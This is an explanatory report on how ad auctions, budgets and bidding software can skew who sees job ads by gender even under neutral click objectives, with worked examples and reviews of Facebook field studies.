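# How neutral objectives produce skewed outcomes in ad auctions and other priced markets

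## How an ad auction decides who sees an ad

Anja Lambrecht and Catherine Tucker ran Facebook ads for careers in science and technology that were open to men and women, and the ads reached fewer women than men. Ali, Korolova and colleagues (2019) note in *Discrimination through optimization* that women were more likely to click, so one would expect software built to collect clicks to have reached more of them.

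Platforms such as Facebook and Google sell advertising space by auction. Each time a person opens a page or scrolls to an ad slot in a feed, the platform's software compares the ads competing for that slot and shows one. An ad's *audience* is the set of people the advertiser has said may see it. The auctions determine which of them actually do, in a stage called *delivery*. An ad's *skew* is the difference between a group's share of the delivery and its share of the audience, or of another stated benchmark.

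### One ad, from order form to screen

Suppose a firm has $20 a day to spend on recruiting apprentice electricians. It writes a headline and some text, adds a picture and a link, and picks an audience. Advertisers can often choose people by age, gender, place, interests or past visits to a website. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has removed much of that choice for job ads. Meta explained in *Toward fairness in personalized ads* (2023) that advertisers may not target housing, job or credit ads by gender or age, and that any area they select must have a radius of at least 15 miles. So the firm asks for all adults within 25 miles of its depot.

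The advertiser also picks a goal, which determines who gets the ad under the rules in Meta's *Bidding Overview*. An advertiser who asks for app installations reaches people likely to install apps, and one who asks for clicks reaches people likely to click. The electrical firm asks for as many clicks as $20 a day will buy. This is a *neutral objective* because a woman's click counts as much as a man's.

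During delivery, each time someone in the audience scrolls towards an empty slot, the platform runs an auction among the ads whose audiences include that person. If the firm's ad wins, it appears on the person's screen, and that single showing is called an *impression*. The next person brings a new auction with a different set of rivals. The mix of men and women who see the ad is the total of all these separate results, and nobody chooses it at any point.

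Because the same person can see an ad several times, delivery can also be measured by *reach*, the number of different people who saw the ad at least once. One measure can show a skew when the other doesn't. Suppose half the audience are women and the ad gets 1,000 impressions, 600 to men and 400 to women. Women's share of impressions is then ten percentage points below their share of the audience. But if the 600 impressions went to 300 men, twice each, and the 400 went to 300 different women, the ad reached as many women as men.

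Ali and colleagues measured reach, whereas *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning* (2023), by the Meta engineers Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues, measured impressions. Advertisers on Meta can no longer choose cleanly between the two, because Meta has merged its Reach and Impressions goals. It now treats a request for reach as a request for impressions combined with the advertiser's setting for how often one person may see the ad.

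### What the winner pays

Suppose three advertisers want the same impression. It is worth 5 cents to the electrical firm, 3 cents to a shoe shop and 2 cents to a film-streaming service, and each bids that amount. In a *second-price* auction, also known as a Vickrey auction, the electrical firm wins and pays 3 cents, the highest losing bid.

This rule is appealing because a bidder gains nothing by bidding more or less than an impression is worth to it. Harvard's course notes *The VCG Mechanism* (2026) prove this case by case. If the firm bid 7 cents instead of 5, the outcome would change only if a rival had bid between 5 and 7, and the firm would then pay more than the impression was worth to it. If it bid 4 cents, the outcome would change only if a rival had bid between 4 and 5, and the firm would then miss an impression it could have bought at a profit.

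More importantly here, the winner's price does not depend on its own bid. The 3 cents the electrical firm pays is the shoe shop's valuation of this particular person. If the shop doubles its bid to 6 cents, the electrical firm loses the impression, even though the firm hasn't changed its campaign and the person is as likely as before to want the job.

Under the simpler *first-price* rule, the winner pays what it bid. A firm that bid its full 5 cents would gain nothing by winning, so bidders "shade" their bids by trying to guess the strongest rival bid and going slightly above it. In this example, a firm that guessed well would bid a fraction over 3 cents. The cost still follows what rivals will pay, but less exactly.

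Both kinds of rule are in use. Exchanges that sell display ads (the banners, images and videos on websites) have switched to first-price auctions. According to *Adaptive Bidding Policies for First-Price Auctions with Budget Constraints under Non-stationarity* (2026), AppNexus, Index Exchange and OpenX switched in 2017 and 2018, and Google Ad Manager had completed the change by the end of 2019. An ad bought through Google may go through two auctions, because Google's *About the Display Network ad auction* describes an internal auction that decides which ads Google will enter in external auctions.

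*VCG in Theory and Practice* (Varian and Harris, 2013) reported that Facebook used a Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, in which each winner pays the value that the other bidders lose because it takes part. When only one slot is for sale, that price is the second-highest bid. Meta's *Bidding Overview* names no pricing rule but advises advertisers to bid their true value. That advice suits a VCG auction but not a first-price auction, so the 2013 description probably still holds in broad outline.

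### How a lower bid can win

So far the highest bid has won. On the large platforms it often does not, because the platform ranks ads by a score in which the bid is only one ingredient. Meta's published formula is:

total value = bid × estimated action rate + ad quality

The bid is what the advertiser will pay for the result it wants, such as a click. The *estimated action rate* is a machine-learning model's prediction of how likely this person is to produce that result. Ad quality is a score for how good or bad the person's experience of the ad is likely to be, based on signs such as how often people hide or report it. Timmaraju and colleagues write the same sum more compactly, as an advertiser bid plus a "quality bid". Their advertiser bid is the money value of one impression, so it already includes the estimated action rate.

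Suppose the electrical firm bids $2 for a click, the shoe shop bids $4, and each ad has a quality score worth 1 cent. The table shows invented figures for two people.

| Person | Ad | Bid per click | Estimated click rate | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | Electrical firm | $2 | 3% | 7 cents (wins) |
| Person A | Shoe shop | $4 | 1% | 5 cents |
| Person B | Electrical firm | $2 | 1% | 3 cents |
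| Person B | Shoe shop | $4 | 1% | 5 cents (wins) |

The firm wins the auction for Person A with half the shop's bid because the model predicts three times as many clicks for the firm's ad as for the shop's. The prediction for Person B is lower, so the firm loses that auction.

Predictions also affect the price. If the platform applies the second-price rule to these scores, the firm needs only to match the shop's 5 cents to win Person A. Subtracting the 1 cent for quality and dividing the remaining 4 cents by the 3% click rate gives a price of about $1.33 per click. At a 4% click rate, the price would be $1. An ad that the model expects people to like is therefore cheaper to deliver. Ali and colleagues record that Facebook used to tell advertisers this in nearly those words.

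Google similarly gives each search ad an Ad Rank, a score that combines the bid with quality and the context of the search. In the example in Google's *Actual cost-per-click (CPC)*, two ads with Ad Ranks of 80 and 50 clear the minimum of 40 for appearing above the search results. The advertiser at 80 pays just enough to beat 50, and the advertiser at 50 pays just enough to beat 40. Google adds that competitors further down can also influence the price, so this is no longer a textbook second-price auction. OpenAI began rolling out a self-serve tool for buying ads in ChatGPT to US advertisers in May 2026, as Axios reported in *OpenAI launches self-serve ad platform* (2026). OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* calls its method a "relevance-weighted, second-price auction".

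### Software that bids, and a budget that has to last

The electrical firm will probably never type in a bid of $2. With *automated bidding*, the advertiser states a goal and a budget, and the platform's software sets the bid in each auction. Meta's *Bid Strategy*, which the company last updated in June 2026, lists four versions:

- Under the lowest-cost strategy, the software looks for the cheapest results and raises its bids as far as it needs to, with no cap.
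- A bid cap does the same up to a limit that the advertiser sets.
- A cost cap aims at a stated cost per result, though Meta does not guarantee it.
- A minimum-return strategy aims at a stated ratio of sales to spending.

The lowest-cost version suits an advertiser who wants to spend the whole budget. The software buys the cheapest results first, and Meta warns that costs can rise as these run out or as the budget grows. OpenAI's *Maximize Results Bid Strategy* describes a similar system, which bids automatically to get the most results for the budget and is now the default for eligible new ad groups.

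In exchange for the convenience, advertisers lose much of their information about the auctions. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, point out that Meta's machine learning controls every term in the total value formula, including the bid, and that Meta does not tell advertisers what it bid for each person or what it cost to show that person the ad. An advertiser can look up how many men and women saw its ad, but not which auctions it lost.

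The software also has to make the $20 last until midnight. If it bid the full value of every impression from the start, the money might be gone by mid-morning, so platforms use *pacing*. In the common form that *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* (2026) analyses, the software multiplies all of a buyer's bids by one number between zero and one. With a multiplier of 0.5, it bids 3 cents for an impression worth 6 cents to the firm, and 2 cents for one worth 4. The same multiplier applies to everybody in the audience, but it changes the result only where the strongest rival bid lies between the reduced bid and the full one. Where rivals bid very little, the firm still wins.

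Under the default setting described in Meta's *Pacing and Scheduling* (updated November 2025), an ad enters every relevant auction and Meta adjusts its bid over the day. An advertiser who needs to spend quickly, such as for a flash sale, can turn off the adjustment and bid the full maximum until the budget runs out. According to OpenAI's *Budget pacing*, ad delivery in ChatGPT may also slow when a campaign is spending ahead of schedule.

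Rivals use this kind of software too, so no bidder faces fixed prices. A campaign's spending depends on the scaled-down bids of all the others, and their bids depend on its own. *Pacing Equilibria in Abstract Mechanisms* notes that second-price markets can have more than one stable outcome, so the same advertisers with the same budgets could settle at different prices.

### Three places where skew can enter

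An advertiser can cause skew through its own targeting. Ali and colleagues recount that in 2016, ProPublica journalists bought housing ads on Facebook that excluded users with particular "ethnic affinities". Meta limits targeting in response to such problems, but the limits don't address skew that arises after an advertiser has chosen a broad audience, as the electrical firm has.

The platform's predictions can also skew who sees the ad (the *prediction effect*). If the model predicts a 3% chance of a click for men and 1% for women, the firm's $2 bid has a total value of 7 cents for a man and 3 cents for a woman, so the ad will be shown more often to men. The model may be wrong about women, but even an accurate prediction can carry an existing disparity into the ad's delivery. Meta gives the example of women who show less interest in physics careers because they have had fewer role models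 in the field.

Competing bids can also skew who sees an ad. Some people are worth more to advertisers than others, and if shops and brands bid more for women, a job ad has to beat a higher bid to reach a woman than to reach a man. This skew is called the *price effect*, the main subject of this report. It can occur even when the data are unbiased and the predictions are correct. Suppose the model predicts that women will click slightly more often than men, so the firm's ad scores 8 cents for a typical woman and 7 cents for a typical man. If the strongest rival ad scores 9 cents for the woman and 5 cents for the man, the man sees the firm's ad and the woman doesn't, even though she was more likely to click on it.

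That would explain the result for the science careers ads, and Lambrecht and Tucker proposed that women cost more to reach. Testing this explanation requires an experiment, because a report that an ad reached 45% women doesn't show which effect produced that figure. Meta also found the causes of skew hard to tell apart, so it designed its Variance Reduction System to work on any skew regardless of cause. The system adjusts bids so that the people who see housing, job and credit ads more closely match the ads' target audiences.

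## How prices turn a neutral objective into a skewed result

Rivals' bids can skew a campaign even when the advertiser has an unlimited budget. *Bidding Strategies with Gender Nondiscrimination Constraints for Online Ad Auctions* (Nasr and Tschantz, 2019) describes an advertiser that values each showing of its ad at 20, whether a man or a woman sees it. Its rivals bid about 5 for men and about 21 for women. In a second-price auction, the advertiser's best bid is 20 for everyone, so it reaches men at a price of about 5 and doesn't reach women. It has the money to outbid its rivals for women, but it would then pay about 21 for a showing worth 20.

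Most campaigns have a fixed budget. This creates a skew even when every impression is worth far more to the buyer than any rival would pay, because the money spent on one expensive impression could often have bought two cheap ones.

### The bid that gets the most from a budget

Suppose a buyer wants as much value as possible for a fixed sum. Each impression has a value v, which is 1 if the buyer wants impressions, or the probability that the person will click if it wants clicks. In a second-price auction, the winner pays the highest rival bid, p, regardless of its own bid. The buyer therefore in effect faces a fixed price for each impression and decides only which ones to buy.

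The buyer should sort the impressions by price per unit of value and buy the cheapest first until the money runs out. The highest price per unit of value it pays, which is that of the last purchase, is the cut-off. If the buyer bids the cut-off multiplied by the impression's value v in every auction, it wins exactly the impressions it would have bought this way. *Multi-Channel Auction Design in the Autobidding World* (2023) uses this buying order to prove that bidding in proportion to value is optimal.

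Aggarwal, Badanidiyuru and colleagues (2024), in *Auto-bidding and Auctions in Online Advertising*, derive the same rule by linear programming. They attach to the budget a number, written here as μ, which is the extra value that one more unit of money would buy. Winning an impression adds v to the buyer's total but uses up money that could have bought μ × p elsewhere. The impression is worth buying if v is greater than μ × p, which is the same as saying that p is below v / μ. So the buyer should follow this rule:

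bid = v / μ

If one more cent would buy 2.5 impressions, for example, the buyer should bid 1 / 2.5 = 0.4 cents for each impression.

The campaign has one budget and therefore one μ, so the buyer bids the same amount for two people with the same v, however strong the competition for each. Suppose the buyer instead bid 0.5 cents for women and 0.3 cents for men. It would buy some women's impressions at almost 0.5 cents and miss men's impressions at just over 0.3 cents. Giving up three of those women's impressions would free about 1.5 cents, enough for nearly five of the men's. A buyer that only counts impressions gains from such swaps until its two bids are equal.

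The software can find the right bid without being given μ or the rivals' bids in advance. *The Complexity of Pacing for Second-Price Auctions* (2021) describes an algorithm by Balseiro and Gur that divides the budget by the number of auctions to get a spending target for each. The software raises its bids after spending less than the target and lowers them after spending more. When the buyer wants impressions, the only feedback the software needs is the amount it spent, so deleting gender from its data would not change its bids or the skew.

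The rule depends on how the rival behaves and how the auction is designed. *Learning vs. Optimizing Bidders in Budgeted Auctions* (2026) finds that a single multiplier is optimal in second-price auctions if the rival's bids do not respond to the buyer's own. *Incentive Compatibility in the Auto-bidding World* (2023) reports that bidding in proportion to value is optimal if and only if the auction is *truthful*, meaning that a bidder with no budget limit does best by bidding its true value.

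Even so, a uniform bid can be a sensible choice where it is not the best one. Search engines sell several ad slots at once, under rules that can reward bidding something other than one's true value. For those auctions, Feldman, Muthukrishnan and colleagues (2008), in *Budget Optimization in Search-Based Advertising Auctions*, studied an advertiser that picks one of two bids at random and uses it for all its keywords. They proved that this strategy can always get at least 63% of the clicks that the best possible strategy would get, and it needs far less information about individual auctions.

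### Two groups and a $14 budget

Suppose groups A and B each offer 10,000 impressions a day, all equally valuable to the buyer. The highest rival bid for an A impression is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1 cent. For a B impression, it is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0.2 and 1.2 cents, so the bid to beat is 0.2 cents higher on average.

A buyer with $14 a day should bid 0.4 cents for everyone. In group A, 40% of the rival bids are below 0.4 cents, so the buyer wins 4,000 impressions. Their prices are spread evenly from 0 to 0.4 cents, so they cost 0.2 cents on average and $8 in all. In group B, only 20% of the rival bids are below 0.4 cents, and they all fall between 0.2 and 0.4 cents. The buyer therefore wins 2,000 impressions there, which cost 0.3 cents on average and $6 in all.

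The buyer values both groups equally and bids the same for both, but Group B, which is half the audience, gets a third of the impressions. The table shows the same calculation for other budgets.

| Daily budget | Bid for everyone | A impressions | B impressions | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | 0.2 cents | 2,000 | 0 | 0% |
| $7 | 0.3 cents | 3,000 | 1,000 | 25% |
| $14 | 0.4 cents | 4,000 | 2,000 | 33% |
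| $62 | 0.8 cents | 8,000 | 6,000 | 43% |
| $98 | 1.0 cents | 10,000 | 8,000 | 44% |
| $120 | 1.2 cents | 10,000 | 10,000 | 50% |

The smallest budget buys no B impressions because it runs out before the bid reaches the price of the cheapest one. Once the bid reaches that price, the buyer wins exactly 2,000 more A impressions than B impressions at any budget up to $98. Each further rise in the bid adds equal numbers from both groups, so this gap becomes a smaller share of the total. This is the theory behind the link between budget and skew that Ali and colleagues measured on Facebook.

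A first-price auction changes the numbers because the buyer pays its own bid. Raising the bid for a group therefore makes every impression the buyer already wins in that group more expensive. The buyer wins fewer B impressions, so raising its bid adds less to its total cost there, and its best plan is to bid somewhat more for B. If the rivals' bids stay the same, the best way to spend a $14 budget is to bid about 0.27 cents for A and 0.37 cents for B. This wins roughly 2,740 A and 1,740 B impressions, so B gets 39% of the total. If the software uses one bid for everyone, the budget allows only 0.32 cents, and B's share falls to 27%.

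### When more money helps, and when it doesn't

In the example, the skew disappears at $120, when the buyer wins every impression. Few advertisers could or would buy every impression in their audience, and many would stop well short because they care about cost as well as volume.

A profit-seeking buyer tries to maximize the value of its impressions minus what it pays for them. Balseiro and Gur's rule for this buyer is to bid v / (1 + μ), where v is the impression's value in money, so it never bids more than v. If an impression is worth 0.8 cents to the buyer, it will spend at most $62 a day, and B's share will stay at 43% even with a $1,000 budget. The same limit on bids is why Nasr and Tschantz's advertiser lost the auctions for women's impressions even though it had no budget limit.

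A target for the average cost per result has a similar effect. Aggarwal and colleagues show that the best bid is still proportional to value, so a strict target limits the buyer much as a small budget would. In the example, a target of about 0.23 cents per impression leads to the same 0.4-cent bid and one-third share for B as the $14 budget.

The result also depends on how the platform stretches the budget. So far the software has lowered its bids to make the money last. It could instead keep its bid high and skip some auctions at random. Gelauff, Goel and colleagues (2020) call this probabilistic pacing in *Advertising for Demographically Fair Outcomes*, and point out that spending then divides between groups in the same proportions as it would with an unlimited budget. If the buyer in the example always bids 0.8 cents but has only $14, it can enter about 23% of the auctions. It wins roughly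 1,810 A and 1,350 B impressions. B's share rises from 33% to 43%, but the total falls from 6,000 impressions to about 3,160, so B gets fewer impressions than before.

The link between budget and skew also depends on how rival bids are spread. Suppose the bids for A still run from 0 to 1 cent, while those for B all fall between 0.4 and 0.6 cents. The average is 0.5 cents for both groups. A buyer with $8 bids 0.4 cents and wins 4,000 A impressions and none from B. With $68 it bids 0.6 cents and wins 6,000 from A and all 10,000 from B, which reverses the skew. Predicting who will see the ad therefore requires knowing the proportion of rival bids in each group that fall below the buyer's own, not just which group costs more on average.

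### Equal prices can hide the skew

An advertiser that suspected a price effect might check the average price it paid for impressions in each group. In the $14 example this would have given a clue, since A impressions cost 0.2 cents on average and B impressions 0.3 cents. But with a small change to the example, the average prices would no longer give this clue, even though the result would still be skewed.

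Suppose the rival bids for A still run evenly from 0 to 1 cent, while those for B run evenly from 0 to 2 cents. A bid of 0.4 cents beats 40% of the rivals for A and 20% of the rivals for B, so the buyer again wins 4,000 and 2,000 impressions. The prices it pays run evenly from 0 to 0.4 cents in both groups, for an average of 0.2 cents in each. The buyer therefore pays the same average price for both groups but reaches half as many people in B, assuming one impression per person. B's share also stays at one third for every budget up to $75, so comparing small and large campaigns within that range would not reveal the problem either.

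The average prices match because the buyer's accounts include a price only when the buyer wins. The typical rival bid for B is twice as high as for A, but the buyer lost the auctions that would show this. The average price paid can even be lower for B when rivals typically bid more for it. If rivals bid 0.1 cents for a fifth of the B impressions and 2 cents for the rest, a buyer bidding 0.4 cents would again get 2,000 B impressions, at half the average price of A.

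For the science careers campaign, Lambrecht and Tucker's *Algorithmic Bias?* (2019) reports an average price per click of $0.12086 for men and $0.12087 for women. Lambrecht and Tucker acknowledge that such similar prices offer little support for a price explanation, but they note that the advertiser set the same maximum bid for both sexes, so it may have lost more of the auctions for women. Settling the question takes evidence about the auctions the ad lost or about what rivals were willing to pay.

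Companies that bid on advertisers' behalf face the same problem when they forecast prices. *Display Advertising with Real-Time Bidding (RTB) and Behavioural Targeting* (2016) explains that a bidder sees the market price only for auctions it wins, which biases its data. *Arbitrary Distribution Modeling with Censorship in Real-Time Bidding Advertising* (2021) adds that a regression model fitted only to those auctions will always predict prices that are too low. Bidders can correct this by also using the auctions they lost, since each loss shows that the price was higher than the bid. In the example, win rates of 40% and 20% would reveal the skew. Advertisers on Meta cannot compare win rates because they do not learn which auctions they lost.

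A skew can arise even if no rival outbids the neutral advertiser. *Toward Controlling Discrimination in Online Ad Auctions* (2019) uses the term *competitive spillover* for the effect of one advertiser's targeting on who sees another's ad, and gives an example with two advertisers. Each has $30 and bids $1 per showing. One wants only women, and the other, the neutral advertiser, wants everybody. Men and women arrive alternately, and the platform breaks ties at random. The neutral advertiser wins every man, because nobody else bids for him, and half the women. After 40 visitors it has spent its $30 showing its ad to 20 men and 10 women. It paid $1 for every showing, and it reached fewer women only because a second advertiser was bidding for them.

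Competition for a group may be stronger because rivals want its members more or because the platform has fewer of them to offer. *Into the Unknown* (Corpus and Koenecke, 2026) lists both reasons.

### When the groups respond differently

So far, every impression in the example has been equally valuable. If the advertiser asks for clicks, its bid rises in proportion to the click rate. The next table again uses the first pair of price ranges (0 to 1 cent for A, 0.2 to 1.2 cents for B) and the $14 budget, and assumes that the platform predicts click rates correctly.

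| B's click rate compared with A's | Bid for A | Bid for B | A impressions | B impressions | B's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 0.51 cents | 0.25 cents | 5,060 | 530 | 9% |
| Equal | 0.40 cents | 0.40 cents | 4,000 | 2,000 | 33% |
| 25% higher | 0.35 cents | 0.44 cents | 3,530 | 2,420 | 41% |
| Twice | 0.25 cents | 0.51 cents | 2,530 | 3,060 | 55% |

If members of B are less likely to click than members of A, the prediction effect adds to the price effect, and the ad reaches almost no one in B. A higher click rate for B counteracts the price effect, but members of B would have to be about 70% more likely to click for the ad to reach both groups equally often.

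In the science careers campaign, women clicked on 0.167% of the impressions they saw and men on 0.131%, so the women's rate was about 27% higher. In the example, B still gets only 41% of the impressions with a lead of that size.

Changing the goal changes v and therefore the bids. Suppose the advertiser asks for completed job applications (a type of *conversion*, in industry terms) instead of clicks. If members of B click 25% more often but are 20% less likely to apply after clicking, an impression in either group yields the same number of applications. The bids are then equal, and B's share returns to 33%. Equality in only one of these two rates therefore does not guarantee equal bids.

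When the goal is reach, a second impression to the same person is worth nothing. Suppose each group contains 2,000 people who each offer five impressions a day, and the highest rival bid for a given person stays the same all day. With $14, a buyer maximizing impressions shows the ad five times each to 800 people in A and 400 in B. If the buyer maximizes reach instead, it pays for only one showing per person, so it can bid much more, about 0.85 cents. It then reaches roughly 1,700 people in A and 1,300 in B, raising B's share of the people reached from 33% to 43%. Changing the goal has the same effect on reach as increasing the budget fivefold, but the skew toward A remains.

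Some of a skew is useful to the buyer. Corpus and Koenecke cite work by Baumann and colleagues showing that when groups differ in how often they engage with an ad, forcing equal delivery lowers performance even if every prediction is perfect. Price differences add to this loss. Even when the groups respond identically, a buyer that insisted on equal numbers of impressions from each group would have to bid more for B than for A, and would get fewer impressions in total for its $14.

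### Why competition does not close the gap

Economists have argued since Gary Becker's work on labour markets in the 1950s that competition works against discrimination. His encyclopedia entry *Discrimination, Economic* summarises the argument. Some employers dislike a group and will give up money to avoid hiring its members. This lowers demand for those workers and pushes their wages below the value of what they produce. Suppose two workers each produce $20 worth of goods an hour, but one earns $20 and the other, from the disfavoured group, earns $16. An employer who looks only at profit hires the second worker and keeps $4 an hour. As other such employers do the same, their demand pulls the wage up towards $20.

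Becker did not think competition would always eliminate discrimination. In his Nobel lecture, *The Economic Way of Looking at Life* (1992), he called employees and customers far more important sources of discrimination than employers, and saw no reason to expect competition to remove discrimination by these two groups unless enough efficient segregated firms could exist. Chicago Booth Review's *How Gary Becker Saw the Scourge of Discrimination* (2015) adds that he expected discrimination in schooling, before people reach the labour market, to persist.

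The evidence is mixed too. *Market Competition and Discrimination* reports a field experiment in Bangladesh in which professional rice buyers judged samples that carried randomly assigned farmers' names. Buyers rated the rice equally good whatever the name, but local buyers who faced little competition offered less when the name belonged to an ethnic minority, which fits Becker's theory. But *Racial Discrimination in the Workplace Does Market Structure Make a Difference* found that stronger competition in firms' product markets had no effect on reports of discrimination, racial wage gaps or the racial make-up of the workforce.

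Even if Becker was entirely right about wages, his argument does not carry over to ad auctions, because it depends on the disfavoured group being cheaper. Lambrecht and Tucker draw this contrast directly, noting that the women whom policymakers want to inform about science careers cost more to reach than men. A profit-minded employer in Becker's market and a profit-minded advertiser in an ad auction both buy the cheaper of two equally useful things, which leads the employer to hire from the group that others avoid and the advertiser to show fewer ads to the group that others want.

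Becker's prejudiced employer loses money by discriminating, so competitors can undercut it. But the shops that cause the skew by outbidding job ads for women's attention may profit from doing so. In data from one online retailer, Lambrecht and Tucker found that women who clicked on an ad were more likely than men who clicked to put a product in their shopping cart. More competition among such shops would further raise the price of reaching women.

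Entry by more neutral advertisers would help less than Becker's reasoning implies. They would buy the cheaper impressions first, raising the price of reaching men, perhaps until it matched the price of reaching women. Equal prices would largely remove the harm in a labour market, where the worker receives the price, but in an ad auction the platform receives it, and the person is affected by which ad appears. Shops that want to reach only women would still take some of the women's impressions and none of the men's, leaving fewer women's impressions for job ads. In the two-advertiser example, showing an ad already costs $1 for either sex, and the neutral ad still reaches twice as many men as women.

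## Testing whether prices skew delivery

Without data on the auctions an advertiser lost, outsiders struggle to tell whether rivals' bids skew real campaigns. Lambrecht and Tucker worked around this by running one ad in 191 countries and testing several explanations for its skew. Ali and colleagues also worked around it, by changing only an ad's budget and recording how the audience changed.

### One careers ad in 191 countries

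Lambrecht and Tucker worked with a small website about careers in science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM). Its ad had a picture and the words "Information about STEM careers". The website ran the ad on Facebook as a separate campaign in each country, open to men and women over 18.

Every campaign began with a maximum bid of $0.20 per click. At the end of each day, the website paused any campaign that had passed 5,000 viewers. If a campaign had not reached 5,000 viewers after a week, the website raised the bid, to at most $0.60. It raised bids in 29 countries, most of them wealthy.

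| Age | Impressions, men | Impressions, women | Women's share | Click rate, men | Click rate, women |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 18–24 | 746,719 | 649,590 | 47% | 0.15% | 0.18% |
| 25–34 | 662,996 | 495,996 | 43% | 0.13% | 0.15% |
| 35–44 | 412,457 | 283,596 | 41% | 0.12% | 0.17% |
| 45–54 | 307,701 | 224,809 | 42% | 0.13% | 0.18% |
| 55–64 | 209,608 | 176,454 | 46% | 0.15% | 0.21% |
| 65+ | 192,317 | 153,470 | 44% | 0.16% | 0.21% |

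Women got 44% of the 4.5 million impressions. In every age group they saw the ad less than men did and clicked on it at a higher rate.

The ad reached an average of 616 people in each combination of country, age group and sex. Within a country and age group, it reached about 228 fewer women than men on average. This gap was larger than the gap in impressions because the women who saw the ad saw it more often than the men did. Counting impressions therefore understates how many women missed it.

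Women received 44% of impressions, and whether that counts as a skew depends on the benchmark. Lambrecht and Tucker report that women were 59% of Facebook's active users worldwide but held only 44% of its profiles, so delivery looks skewed compared with active users but not with profiles. Neither benchmark is quite right, because pausing campaigns at about 5,000 viewers gave a small country almost as much weight as a large one. A better benchmark would be women's share of the adult audience in each country.

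### The explanations they rejected

Lambrecht and Tucker first asked whether Facebook's software had learned that women were less likely to click. They rejected this explanation because the women who saw the ad clicked more often than the men who saw it.

That evidence is weaker than it looks, because a click rate covers only the people who saw the ad. Suppose every man has a 0.13% chance of clicking, while 40% of women have a 0.17% chance and the other 60% have a 0.05% chance. If the platform shows the ad only to people with at least a 0.1% chance, it will reach every man but only those 40% of women. The women who see the ad will click more often than the men, although the average woman, at about 0.1%, is less likely to click than the average man.

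Higher prices for women could also explain their higher click rate. The ad's maximum bid per click was the same for everyone, so it could win against a high rival bid only when the person's predicted click rate was high. If rivals bid more for women, the women who saw the ad would be unusually likely to click.

A small survey avoids this selection problem. Lambrecht and Tucker asked 152 Americans to imagine seeing the ad and rate their chance of clicking from 1 to 5. Men averaged 2.05 and women 2.11, which is not a significant difference. The survey gives no sign that women found the ad less appealing, though the software could still have wrongly predicted that they would.

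Lambrecht and Tucker also considered whether Facebook might be trying to get equal numbers of clicks from each group, which would mean showing the ad less to groups that click more. They rejected this because clicks varied widely between age groups. But men's and women's clicks were close within most age groups, such as 413 and 414 at ages 45 to 54, and also in total, at 3,570 and 3,507. This may be a coincidence, and they know of no evidence that Facebook has such a policy, but comparing age groups doesn't rule out balancing by sex.

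A shortage of women on Facebook is a less likely explanation. In the United States, women made up 54% of users and posted more likes and comments than men. Facebook's advertising tools also counted 33 million American women as interested in science or engineering, compared with 26 million men.

Finally, Lambrecht and Tucker tested whether the software had learned local prejudice against women's careers. If it had, the gap should have been wider in countries where women had less access to work or education. World Bank data on women's employment, girls' schooling and legal equality did not explain the gap in reach, and neither did national income. However, the equality index covered only 42 countries, and they grouped countries without data with those below the median. When they used impressions instead of reach, the gap was significantly narrower where more girls attended secondary school,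 which fits the prejudice explanation, but significantly wider where more women worked.

### Evidence that rivals would pay more for women

The website paid about 12 cents per click for either sex, but impressions shown to women cost more because women clicked more often. At the average click rates of 0.167% for women and 0.131% for men, a thousand impressions cost roughly 20 cents for women and 16 cents for men. This difference fits a price effect, but it could also arise because the software bids more for people who are more likely to click.

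To get a better guide to rivals' demand, Lambrecht and Tucker collected the bids that Facebook suggested to advertisers in 2016 for each age group and sex in each country. These bids averaged 45 cents and were about 5 cents higher for women. In their regression, the extra amount for women was about 12 cents at ages 25 to 34, 10 cents at 35 to 44 and only 1 cent at 18 to 24. This broadly matches women's share of impressions, which was lower at 25 to 44 than at 18 to 24. The match is poorer at older ages, because the extra amount was only 3 cents at 45 to 54, where women got 42% of impressions, but 8 cents from age 55, where they got about 45%.

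Suggested bids are only a stand-in for what rivals actually bid, and Facebook did not explain how it calculated them. A more direct test would have been to run separate campaigns for men and women and compare the prices. Lambrecht and Tucker tried this, but Facebook rejected the campaigns because its rules barred employment ads aimed at one sex.

Lambrecht and Tucker also used the retailer data described earlier to examine why rivals might pay more to reach women. The US retailer, which sold items such as skateboard decks and coat racks, had run separate campaigns for men and women with the same products and wording. Women's lead over men in adding products to their carts was largest among younger customers. This explains why one shop might bid more for women, but it doesn't show how much rivals bid against the careers ad. Lambrecht and Tucker call their evidence on rivals' bids suggestive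 rather than conclusive.

### The same campaign on three other platforms

Lambrecht and Tucker then ran similar ads in the United States on Google's display network, Instagram and Twitter, spending $181 on Google and budgeting about $100 for each of the others. The table's costs per thousand impressions for Google and Instagram are calculated from click rates and prices per click. The Google figures leave out the 13% of impressions for which Google did not know the person's gender.

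| Platform | Women's share of impressions | Click rate, women | Click rate, men | Cost per 1,000 impressions, women | Cost per 1,000 impressions, men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google display network | 41% | 1.71% | 0.97% | $3.40 | $1.80 |
| Instagram | 14% | 0.27% | 0.59% | $4.70 | $5.60 |
| Twitter | 44% | not reported | not reported | $0.59 | $0.71 |

Men got more impressions on all three platforms, but the causes may have differed. On Google, as on Facebook, women clicked more than men and their impressions cost more. On Instagram, men clicked more than twice as often as women, so software optimising for clicks would have favoured them even if men's and women's impressions had cost the same. Lambrecht and Tucker acknowledge that this may have widened the gap.

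They also note that advertising to women was much more expensive on Instagram, at $1.74 per click against $0.95 for men. But each impression shown to a woman cost less, so women's lower click rate more than accounts for the difference. Women's impressions were cheaper on Twitter too. Prices paid can't disprove a price effect, but these prices give little support to the claim that women cost more to reach on those two platforms.

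### Changing only the budget

Ali and colleagues tested the price explanation with an experiment. If women cost more to reach, their share should rise with the budget.

The researchers ran identical Facebook ads with daily spending limits of $1, $2, $5, $10, $20 and $50, with several copies at each level. They did this once for all US users and once for audiences built from random phone numbers. Each phone list contained a million numbers, of which Facebook matched about 220,000 to users. The lists did not overlap, so the copies could not bid against each other for the same person.

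Men made up over 55% of the people reached by ads with very low budgets and under 45% of those reached by ads with high budgets. The correlation between the budget and men's share was −0.88 for all US users and −0.73 for the phone lists, where −1 would mean that men's share fell in a perfectly straight line as the budget rose. Ali and colleagues calculated that the probability of such correlations arising by chance was below 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000, respectively. A correlation measures how closely men's share followed the budget, so these figures alone don't show which audience had the larger change in men's share.

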